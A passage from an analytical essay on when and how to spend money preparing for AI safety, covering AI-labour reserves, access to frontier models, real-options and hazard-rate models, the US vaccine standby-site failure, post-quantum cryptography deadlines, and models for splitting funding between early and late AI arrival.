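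A budget for AI labour is closer to what most organisations could manage. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on human salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might need to go on AI labour instead. She proposed tracking that spending separately so that the funder could see whether its share was rising as fast as the AIs were improving. She also argued that a large AI company will find it very hard to redirect its AI labour to safety all at once, so it should raise the share spent on safety gradually beforehand.

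Finally, a funder can prepare the decision itself. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes a procedure for very large grants.

1. A research group gets about $5 million for a year to show that its automated method does more for safety as it gets more money. The group and the funder agree beforehand on what evidence would be convincing.
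2. If the evidence arrives, the funder quickly adds about $14 million, and the two sides agree on the next milestone.
3. If the results still hold up, the funder adds about $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the method at scale. This could happen only a few months after the second grant.

This is an option to expand. By the time the $108 million decision comes, the funder has seen two rounds of results, settled most of the questions that would otherwise take months, and overcome much of the hesitation that large sums cause. The weak point is the measure of safety. A group paid to raise a number may raise it without making anything safer, and Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen. He says funders should stop a programme if its measures keep failing in this way. That seems reasonable for the first grant, but a failure that nobody notices until after the third would be expensive.

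### Will the best models be for sale?

All these reserves depend on being able to buy or run good AI models during the window. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that outsiders could lose access in two ways. A company might refuse to sell its best models, to protect its secrets. Or it might sell them at a price few could pay, because it could use the same computing power to train a stronger system. Owning chips would help outsiders cope with high prices, but a company could still refuse to sell to them.

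In October 2025, Cotra thought good models would probably still be for sale at the beginning of the window, because the leading companies were close together and a company with rivals just behind it needs the revenue. She was much less sure about what would happen later. If each company's AI speeds up its own research, a small lead can grow into a large one, and a company far ahead of its rivals can keep its best system to itself. *What's the short timeline plan?*, another post by Hobbhahn, takes this as its default scenario, with one or a few projects protected by the US government and their most advanced models closed to the public.

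The worked example shows roughly how much this matters. If companies refuse to sell, the reserve produces nothing. With a 6-month lag, the reserve's average output falls below that of fixed preparation once the chance of refusal passes 29%, and the planner should then hold no reserve of this kind. With a 2-month lag, the threshold is 46%. If companies sell only models that are half as productive, the reserve isn't worth holding even with a 2-month lag, because its average output is 5.6, compared with 6 for fixed preparation.

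If Cotra is right that access is most likely early in the window, this is another reason to want a short lag and to negotiate access while companies still want customers.

### What to fix now

Fixed preparation should go to things that a reserve couldn't supply later. Cotra's test is to ask what the AIs at that time will be worst at compared with people working today. Those AIs will understand their situation better than anyone can now and will think faster. People working now have more calendar time, so they should do the things that need a lot of it.

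Physical infrastructure is Cotra's main example. Factories and stockpiles of protective equipment take years to set up, and AI may become good at designing a defence before it is good at making ten billion copies of it. She expects AIs to be best at tasks where success shows quickly. A trainer can read and approve a plan in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether an AI can run a year-long project with thousands of people.

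Her other example is social consensus. An idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI down and use computing power for shared problems needs years to become familiar. If nobody in government has heard of it when the window opens, nobody may think to ask the AIs to work out the details. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that organisations ideally need years to build a credible track record with policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and that late funding is a poor substitute for those years.

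By Cotra's test, people should also leave a good deal of technical safety research for the window, because much of it looks like ordinary machine learning research, which is what AI systems already do best. The exception is research the planner needs in order to trust the AIs' work, since AIs are of little use as a reserve if nobody can check what they produce.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* also ranks preparations partly by how much they gain from an early start, and it puts computer security near the top. Some protections have to be designed into the chips, and engineers have to attack and repair them repeatedly before production. Government agencies that know how to break into companies need to be involved from the beginning. The post gives defending the wider world a lower priority because AI strong enough to defend against dangerous AI will probably be able to manage its own deployment.

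This at least partly conflicts with Cotra's advice on stockpiles. Her view seems more convincing for physical goods, because even a clever AI needs factories. But she also thinks robotics is advancing quickly and that very capable AIs might run much of their own physical production within a year or two. If so, a stockpile would matter most in a short window and much less in a long one, as is usual for fixed preparation.

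### When somebody called on the reserve

The United States tried to keep flexible capacity for making vaccines, with poor results. In the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccines weren't broadly available until the virus had spread through the population. In 2012 the US health department signed contracts for three standby sites, which were supposed to deliver at least 50 million doses within four months of a new flu pandemic. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the outcome.

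The government spent about $400 million on building and refitting the sites and on training, but its orders averaged only about $4 million a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials estimated that keeping a single facility ready costs $30–60 million a year. When a government team reviewed the programme in 2018, two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

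The contracts allowed the sites to serve commercial customers, which could have kept them busy, but drug companies worried that the government would push them out in an emergency. The agency in charge avoided officially declaring sites ready, because it would then have owed them fees that it had no money to pay.

When Covid-19 came, the agency quickly reserved space at the two sites still in the programme, paying more than $750 million. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* reports that the agency skipped competitive bidding so that private companies couldn't take the space first. But the sites then had to hire staff and set up quality controls that a busy factory would already have had. One stopped production from April to July 2021 after cross-contamination, and its contract ended that November. None of the sites could make vaccines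 reliably at the scale the programme had promised.

GAO distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (skilled workers, materials and quality control). The government had bought capacity and assumed capability would be there when needed. By officials' estimates, $750 million would have kept two facilities ready for six to twelve years.

A reserve of AI chips could fail in the same way. Renting the chips to businesses would keep the hardware running, but it wouldn't teach the owner how to run safety research on it. Customers might also pay less for chips that the owner could take back at short notice. Regularly using the capacity for its intended purpose is a more promising way to maintain it, as with the steadily rising AI budget that Cotra recommends. A funder who has never spent $10 million on AI labour should probably expect a long delay in putting the first $100 million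 to use.

Emergency grantmaking after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 went better. FTX's charitable foundation had promised money to hundreds of people who now wouldn't receive it, or who feared having to give it back. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for applications and needed extra staff to handle them. Cotra had worked there as a researcher for six years without making a grant. She told 80,000 Hours that she then made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

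She had no practice either, but most of the slow work was done before the emergency began, which helps explain why this reserve worked when the vaccine sites didn't. She already knew the field and had opinions about technical research. Her employer had the money and a working process for paying it out, and another funder had already chosen many of the applicants. The individual grants were also small compared with the billion-dollar decisions that a funder might face in the window.

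At that speed, Cotra couldn't look into any of the grants in much depth. She found that unsatisfying, and when she took charge of technical safety grants in late 2023, she tried the opposite approach, a narrow and very detailed call for better tests of AI agents. It took until the middle of 2024 and led to $25 million in grants. Nobody seems to have compared the results of the fast and slow grants, so it is hard to know how much quality a funder gives up by moving that fast.

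## When does committing now beat waiting for information?

The owner of the widget factory can wait a year for news about the price and still build. People preparing for the window can't count on that, because the window may open during the year. Suppose there is a probability p that the town will withdraw the owner's planning permission before next year. Waiting was worth 773 and is now worth 773 × (1 − p), while building at once is still worth 600. If p is above about 22%, the owner should build at once.

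An unknown deadline isn't always a reason to hurry, though. Some preparation takes so long that it will probably finish too late even if it starts today, and in that case the money would do more good in reserve.

### An option that can expire

McDonald and Siegel's threshold rule lets the firm wait forever. Now let h be the hazard rate, per year, at which the chance to prepare disappears. In every short period the planner may lose the option altogether, so the option has to gain value faster while it survives. (A lender charges more to a borrower who may default for the same reason.) The required return rises from r to r + h, and the equation for b becomes

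½s²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + h) = 0.

The planner should still invest when the project's value reaches b/(b − 1) times its cost. With r and d at 4%, volatility at 20% and h at 20% a year, b(b − 1) = 0.24/0.02 = 12, so b is 4. The threshold is then 1.33 times the cost, down from 2 times when h is zero.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance that the option expires within a year | Threshold, as a multiple of cost |
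|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 18% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 39% | 1.21 |
| 69% | 50% | 1.18 |

The first two columns differ because the constant hazard rate h applies only to the probability that the option is still open, which shrinks over time. The chance that the option survives for t years is e⁻ʰᵗ.

Most of the fall in the threshold happens at low hazard rates. A hazard rate of 5% removes 40% of the margin above cost that the firm would otherwise demand. At a volatility of 40%, a hazard rate of 20% lowers the threshold from 3.7, its value without a deadline, to about 1.8.

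The last row of the table roughly matches the current view of Lifland and his colleagues, who think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is about 11% a year, which gives a threshold of 1.44. An intelligence explosion would come nearer the end of the window than the start, so his hazard rate for the window's opening should be higher. Lifland and Erdil disagree strongly about timelines, but on either view a threshold of 2 is too high. The exact multiples don't carry over to safety projects, whose payoff is a probability, but the direction of the result should.

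The formula assumes that preparation already made keeps its value when the window opens. A stockpile of masks would, but safety tests written for this year's models might not. If the opening of the window also wiped out the finished project, the project would have fewer years to repay its cost, and the planner should be more cautious about starting. With the same numbers and h at 20%, the yearly benefit needed to justify starting would rise from 8% of the project's cost to 32%.

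### Work that takes years to finish

In most models of waiting, a firm can act on good news almost at once. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that when projects take years to build, more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner.

Suppose a firm has a half-built plant that will cost another 80 to finish. If the finished plant will be worth either 90 or 110, with equal probability, the firm will complete it in both cases and gain 20 on average. If it will be worth either 50 or 150, the firm will abandon it in the bad case and gain 70 in the good one, for an average of 35. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the half-built plant more valuable. A rival that waits for the good case before starting to build will earn nothing from it for years.

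When construction takes a long time, uncertainty raises both the benefit and the cost of waiting. Jeon and Nishihara (2025) review this literature in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* and point out that a firm's option to abandon the project strengthens its incentive to invest by limiting the possible loss.

Which effect is stronger depends on the length of the lag. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the model exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty always discourages investment. The working paper *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* specifies that, with a long enough lag, the profit the firm demands before investing first rises with uncertainty and then falls. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

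The effect seems modest. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models something like an electric utility, which must meet uncertain demand and pays for both shortages and idle capacity. When construction took one year, more uncertainty made the utility wait longer. When it took eight years, uncertainty affected the utility's plan much less, and for plausible numbers more uncertainty brought investment forward slightly. Intuitively, a utility that waits another month learns about one more month of demand but still has to guess about the next eight years.

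A safety planner is probably more like the utility than the widget maker, because the main worry is being short of something when it is needed. But in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, the gain from more uncertainty comes from very large successes, and the benefit of a safety project is limited because it can't reduce the chance of disaster below zero. So for long projects, uncertainty about how useful the work will be is a weak reason to wait, and probably also a weak reason to hurry.

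Jeon and Nishihara show that uncertainty about construction time always makes a firm invest earlier, if the average time stays the same. Each extra year of delay reduces the present value of the project's income by less than the year before, so the firm gains more from finishing a few years early than it loses from finishing the same number of years late. At a discount rate of 10% net of growth, a project that is equally likely to take one year or nine is as good as one that takes 4.2 years for certain.

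The same arithmetic works with a hazard rate in place of the discount rate. If the window opens at a constant rate of 20% a year, a project that takes exactly five years has a 37% chance of finishing before it opens. A project that is equally likely to take one year or nine has a 49% chance. Planners should therefore be fairly tolerant of research whose duration nobody can predict, as long as it might finish early.

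That tolerance has limits. If the window were certain to open in six years, the predictable project would always finish in time, while the unpredictable one would do so only half the time. Projects with uncertain durations also often take longer on average. One of Jeon and Nishihara's examples is Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor begun in 2005, which its builders expected to finish in 2009 but didn't finish until 2022.

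### When the unknown is a date

Standard real options models assume uncertainty about how much a project will be worth. For the window, much of the uncertainty is about when something will happen. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda (2011) found in *Real options with unknown-date events* that two of the usual results don't hold when the date is uncertain. More uncertainty about the date can speed up investment as well as delay it, and can make the option to invest less valuable.

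In the model, a firm has a product ready to launch at a cost it can't recover. Profits in the market grow until some unknown date and then shrink, perhaps because a better product has appeared. By waiting a little longer, the firm gives up the profit it would have made, but it saves some interest on the launch cost and avoids a loss if the market turns just after the launch. The avoided loss counts in proportion to the hazard rate at that moment. The firm should launch when the profit it is giving up equals the saved interest plus this weighted loss.

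The spread of possible dates affects the decision only through the hazard rate at the time the firm would otherwise act. Suppose two forecasts centre on 2030. The narrow one gives a 20% chance to 2029, 60% to 2030 and 20% to 2031. The broad one gives equal chances to every year from 2027 to 2033.

| Forecast | Chance that the event comes in 2027 | Chance that it comes in 2030, if it hasn't come before |
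|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0% | 75% |
| Broad | 14% | 25% |

A firm about to launch in 2027 has more reason to wait under the broad forecast than under the narrow one. A firm about to launch in 2030 has more reason to wait under the narrow forecast, because 2030 is the most dangerous year in that forecast.

Here is an example of the second result, again with invented numbers. A product will be ready at the start of 2030. It costs 100 to launch and earns 50 a year until a better product appears, either at the end of 2029 or at the end of 2033, with equal chances. If the better product appears in 2029, the firm doesn't launch and loses nothing. If it appears in 2033, the firm earns 200, for a profit of 100. The right to launch is therefore worth 50. Now suppose the earlier date is uncertain too, with equal chances of the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. The average date is the same, but there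 is now a one-in-four chance that the firm launches, earns only 50 and so loses 50. The right to launch is worth only 37.5, and waiting until 2031 would make it worth even less.

More uncertainty about a share price can't hurt the holder of an option, who sees the price before deciding, but more uncertainty about an event's date can hurt a firm deciding when to invest. The firm is safe if the event comes before it invests and does well if the event comes much later, but it has no protection if the event comes just after it has invested. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda find that extra uncertainty destroys value when it moves enough probability into the period just after investment.

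Here the event hurts people who have just committed, whereas an expiring option hurts people who have waited. Slow preparation for the window carries both risks. A funder who puts everything into a three-year training programme loses most of the benefit of that money if the window opens next year, but one who waits has no programme if the window opens in four years. A forecast concentrated on 2027 is a good reason not to begin such a programme in December 2026, while a broad forecast with the same average date would be a much weaker reason.

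### What a forecast is worth

The worked example gives rough figures for this. Under the same assumptions as before, with an activation lag of 6 months, a planner who doesn't know the window length T does best by fixing about 80% of the budget, which gives a 0.384 chance of success.

If the planner could learn the window length T before dividing the budget, the best choice would be all fixed preparation for a 3-month window, all flexible capacity for a 36-month window, and either for a 12-month window. The chance of success, averaged over the three lengths, would be 0.45. This is about 6.6 percentage points higher than under the best plan made without knowing T, and that difference is the value of the information. It is more than twice the gain from cutting the activation lag from 6 months to 2.

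The planner doesn't need to know the window's exact length, though, because both uses of the money do equally well in the 12-month window. Learning only whether the window will last 36 months gives the full 6.6 points, as does learning only whether it will last 3 months. A forecast of whether the window will be long that is right 85% of the time gives about half as much.

Against this gain stands the chance that the window opens before the forecast arrives. If it does, the planner still has the whole budget unspent. At best the money then works as flexible capacity, which gives a 0.300 chance of success. At worst it is useless, because nobody has arranged anything to spend it on. If p is the chance that the window opens during the wait, and unspent money works as flexible capacity, waiting pays when

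0.45 × (1 − p) + 0.300 × p > 0.384,

which means when p is below about 44%. If unspent money is useless, the second term disappears and p has to be below about 15%.

| What the planner learns | Unspent money | Highest acceptable chance of opening | Longest wait at a 20% hazard rate | Longest wait if the window has an even chance of opening each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window length | Works as flexible capacity | 44% | 35 months | 10 months |
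| The window length | Useless | 15% | 10 months | 3 months |
| Half as valuable a forecast | Works as flexible capacity | 28% | 20 months | 6 months |
| Half as valuable a forecast | Useless | 8% | 5 months | 1 month |

Whether the unspent money is usable matters more here than how good the forecast is. A planner with a usable reserve and a mediocre forecast can wait about twice as long as one with a perfect forecast and an unusable reserve. Shortening the activation lag from 6 months to 2 raises the 44% to 79%, so a planner with a fast reserve loses very little by waiting. Planners who want to delay a decision on AI safety spending should probably spend something on the reserve first.

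### Adding the lead time

In these figures, fixed preparation is ready as soon as the planner pays for it. In practice it has a lead time, L. If the planner commits now, the work is ready at L, and if the planner first waits for a time w, it is ready at L + w. Committing now therefore helps only if the window opens between L and L + w, because neither version is ready before then and both are ready afterward.

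Money committed to a half-built stockpile may also be lost when the window opens, while unspent money could still act as a reserve. Suppose unfinished preparation is worth nothing, and compare a planner who commits 80% of the budget today with one who waits to learn T. If T turns out to be 12 months, the second planner keeps the money flexible, since flexible money yields as much work and needs no lead time.

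| When the window opens | Success if the planner commits now | Success if the planner waits to learn T |
|---|---|---|
| Before L | 0.118 | 0.300 |
| Between L and L + w | 0.384 | 0.300 |
| After L + w | 0.384 | 0.450 |

Committing now beats waiting only in the middle row, which covers the sixth year from now for a project with a five-year lead time and a one-year wait. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, the window has a 7% chance of opening in that year and a 63% chance of opening before the project is ready, even if work starts now.

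The most urgent projects are those that could be ready just before the window is likely to open, rather than the slowest ones, as is often assumed. A project with a long lead time is more likely to finish too late even if it starts now, so delaying it by a year often changes nothing. For someone who expects the window to open in 2028, the urgent work is work that takes about a year, and a five-year programme would help mainly if the window opened later than expected.

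But the table's assumption that the planner learns T during the wait favors waiting. Without that information, both planners would have 0.384 in the last row. A funder who will eventually pay for a slow project regardless of what they learn gains nothing by delaying in the last row and loses in the middle row.

Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that a long project can also be worth starting simply because it would do a great deal of good if it finished in time. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. These estimates depend on his forecast. If transformative AI had an even chance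 of arriving each year, the same book would keep about 3%.

### Will the news come in time?

The choice between committing now and waiting depends on whether waiting brings information. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve "until the events are upon us", when only knee-jerk responses will still be possible. On this view, someone who postpones preparation until the experts agree is in effect choosing the bluntest and least effective responses.

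One reply is that partial information arrives all the time, and some of it has been dramatic. Ord himself cites a graph in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 over five years. Estimates in a large survey of AI researchers were about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022. In the worked example, even a forecast that is wrong 15% of the time improves the decision.

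Still, a lot of news has not produced a settled answer. Ord notes that after 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, and that both remained very wide. Kokotajlo's then moved earlier again during 2026. Someone who had waited since 2023 for the two of them to agree would still be waiting.

How early information arrives matters as much as how much we learn from it. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gave about a year's notice at most. That is enough time to negotiate access to AI models or set up a procedure for large grants, but too little for a project that takes five years.

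In the worked example, the useful information is about the window's length, T, but most forecasts are about when the window opens. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research do help estimate T, because a faster feedback loop should mean a shorter window. But some of the best evidence may come only in the first months of the window, from watching whether progress keeps accelerating. By then, the planner can redirect only flexible capacity.

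Ord's argument therefore seems right about slow preparation but too strong about other kinds. Before delaying a project, a planner can ask what specific news would change the decision, when it is likely to come, and whether that would leave enough time to finish the work. A general expectation of knowing more next year doesn't answer these questions, since it is reasonable every year.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

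Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for over a decade. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate secretly without already sharing a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the usual methods, and nobody knows when one will exist. Replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics, but deploying them across the internet takes years.

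In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that the switch has to come before the quantum computer does, and sooner still for information that must stay secret for a long time. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives the rule as an inequality. An organisation should worry if

X + Y > Z,

where

- X is how many years the information has to stay secret,
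- Y is how many years the switch will take, and
- Z is how many years remain until someone can break the current methods.

How long data must stay secret matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it later. If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and switching to new encryption takes 10, the hospital has a problem unless the current methods hold for at least 30 years. If the switch alone takes longer than the current methods hold, systems will fail before their owners can replace them, and Mosca says there will be no quick fix.

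In the terms used for the window, Y is the lead time and Z is the time until the window opens. X is often zero. For example, a stockpile only has to exist when people need it. X isn't zero for computer security at an AI company, because if spies steal a model this year, better security later can't undo the theft.

The inequality is useful because it doesn't require a good estimate of Z. An organisation only has to decide whether Z could plausibly be smaller than X + Y. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). If Y is that large, an organisation that feels sure no quantum computer will arrive for a decade could still need to start at once.

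Governments had begun to act on this before December 2026. The original target for US federal systems was 2035, but an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the most sensitive ones up to the end of 2030, at least for the methods computers use to agree on secret keys. Google had set itself a target of 2029 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies including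 Apple, Google and Microsoft signed, backed the call without setting a date. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. Both companies moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

Other deadlines didn't change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent action but still advised following its existing timetable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* notes that the British deadline for the highest-priority work was still the start of 2031. US agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The people who moved their own deadlines furthest had seen the weaknesses for themselves.

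Estimates of Z had mostly been based on progress in quantum computing, and few covered AI doing mathematics, which is where the new weaknesses came from. Organisations that had already started the replacement were better off anyway, because it protects against both. This is a point in favour of preparation that works against several causes of trouble, since its value depends less on forecasting the right one.

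Waiting had some value here too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, but anyone who had rushed to adopt it would have had to start again. Otto reports that other Anthropic research, from the same week as the NSA's notice, weakened the mathematics behind two of the main approved replacement standards. That research didn't break the standards in practice, but it left the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

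A planner who waited for those doubts to clear might wait for decades. Security engineers instead recommend crypto-agility: keeping a record of where an organisation uses cryptography, and building systems that let it replace one method with another without disruption. Agility makes an early commitment cheaper to reverse, as a resale value does for the widget factory, so the planner has less reason to wait for certainty about which standard is best.

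The two AI companies plan to finish in months what others have scheduled over years, which suggests that lead times depend partly on money and attention. But Mosca warned that rushing is expensive and disruptive, and leads to vulnerable implementations. A power company with old equipment and few specialists may not be able to rush at all. Even the fastest movers rely on work that others started long ago. NIST had published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024, so companies only had to install them. For much of AI safety, nobody has yet written the equivalent of those standards, so a late increase in funding would have nothing finished to install.

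## How should money and effort be split between early and late arrival?

A detailed plan for applying today's safety techniques at today's AI companies could be very useful in 2027 and obsolete by 2036. A research field founded this year might have little to offer before 2032. Funders and researchers have to decide how to divide money and effort between work that helps if the window opens early and work that helps only if it opens late. The simplest rule is to divide the money in proportion to the probabilities, so that a 20% chance of early arrival gets 20% of the money. There are good reasons to depart from that rule, some of which favor spending more on early arrival and others more on late arrival.

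### The case for putting research off

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that most research on specific dangers should wait. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and wrote that people are nearsighted about dangers that far away. In his example, someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought that research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later.

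Some kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether a large effort is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner it turns, the less it wastes.
- Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and anything else that lasts and costs little to maintain.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an hour of building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work.
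- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord advised concentrating on the first three for about a decade and leaving most specialist research for later. That decade is over, and although Ord's median is now 2038, close to the survey's 2040, it is only 12 years away, while the survey's was 26 years away in 2014. Even someone who accepted all his reasoning then should probably now be doing much more direct research.

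The next day, a commenter on the essay raised a different problem. If most safety research will happen after year 20, a year of research today is a much larger share of the total for AI that comes in 10 years than for AI that comes in 50.

### Why early arrival may deserve more than its share

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this point by comparing an extra unit of work on AI that arrives within 20 years with an extra unit on AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

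The model assumes that nobody knows much about how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose the problem could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands in that range. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the work. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points on top of 1,000 researcher-years, and a tenth as much on top of 10,000. In general, the value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work that everyone will do before the deadline.

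Work done today may also be poorly aimed, so the model multiplies it by a relevance factor, n. If a scenario has probability p, an extra unit of work on it is worth p × n/r. Dividing the early value by the late one gives

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early/p_late) × (n_early/n_late) × (r_late/r_early).

The last ratio is the other way up because more total work makes each extra unit less valuable.

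Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. If the medians of 1.5 and 10 stay the same, work on early arrival is worth more as long as early arrival has more than about a 6% chance.

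This assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second version makes the opposite extreme assumption, that work attracts more work and so grows exponentially. If people have already done h units, one extra unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h from then until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the value of the extra unit no longer depends on the date of the deadline. The extra unit is worth p/h, and the value of early work relative to late work becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable.

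Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that late-arrival work is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts. He tentatively concluded that people should put more into preparing for early arrival. He suspected that people avoided this work for fear of embarrassment, because if early arrival has a 1% chance, then 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look as if they wasted their time.

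The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion. Early work is worth 0.12 times as much as late work if we combine the lowest figures in the first three rows, and 153 times as much if we combine the highest.

These figures are also eleven years old. "Early" meant before 2035, and Ord now puts nearly half the probability before then. A dividing line five years from now might be more useful. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within that time, which makes the first ratio 0.25, close to the old 0.22. Lifland and his colleagues expect arrival much sooner, and their forecast would put the ratio well above 1.

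Relevance probably favours early-arrival work more than it did in 2015, because researchers can now test their ideas on models similar to the ones they are worried about. The ratio of work already done has probably shifted in favour of adding late-arrival work. Much current safety research studies today's language models, which helps most if AI arrives soon, so late-arrival work may now be the less developed of the two. If so, the first version of the model would favour early-arrival work more strongly than in 2015, and the growth version would favour late-arrival work more strongly.

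### From one extra unit to a whole budget

The model's assumptions about where the next unit of work should go can also be used to divide a whole budget. If returns are logarithmic and work aimed at one date is useless for the other, the best plan makes the total work for each date, including other people's, proportional to that date's probability.

Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, and a funder has 100 to spend. All numbers here are invented.

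| What others contribute | Funder's best spending on early arrival | Funder's best spending on late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 |
| 200 to late arrival | 60 | 40 |
| 400 or more to late arrival | 100 | 0 |
| 200 to late arrival and 50 to early arrival | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, the total is 300, so early arrival should get 60. Only this funder can provide it, because the others will contribute after the early deadline. In the last row, others have already covered most of what early arrival needs, and the funder again spends 20.

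So to choose a sensible split, a funder needs to consider what everyone else is doing and how much money will become available later, as well as its own forecast. But the assumption that the two kinds of work don't overlap is too strong. A researcher who trains on problems for a 2028 arrival can usually move to other problems if arrival comes later, so the exact split matters less.

### How fast to spend an endowment

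A foundation with invested money faces a related choice about how much of it to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats this as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time instead of a single action.

In their model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their best guesses for the main inputs, the model looks like this:

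- Money: dM/dt = gM − x − y
- Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is the funder's money, g is its growth rate, and x and y are yearly spending on research and influence. R and I are the funder's accumulated research and influence. Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more research a year, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence loses half its value in under three years, but is easier to gain for a funder that already has some. The factor c falls over time as others compete for influence.

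The model combines the two stocks into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The program averages Q over the possible arrival dates, with a small discount for other catastrophes, and searches for the spending path that gives the highest average.

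Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Their model recommended roughly these yearly rates up to 2030.

| How hard success is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Making the problem harder raises the best spending rate when AGI is close and lowers it when AGI is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. If a funder has decades left but can't soon reach the steep part of the curve, it does better to save until it can. A funder with only a few years has no time to save, so it has to spend heavily and hope to get far enough.

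The gains from the best spending path also varied a lot. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, it raised the average chance of success by about 39% in relative terms for a medium problem with a 2030 median, by 15% with a 2040 median, and by less than 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

Higher discount rates and more slowly diminishing returns favour faster spending. Slower growth of the funder's money lowers the best spending rate, but in their runs the best rate stayed above what funders were actually spending. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its money, because it can reach the steep part of the curve quickly. The best rate also rose when the model included a warning period just before arrival and, more surprisingly, when research was highly serial, so that each advance made the next more expensive. They had not explained the result for serial research, which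 is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single run.

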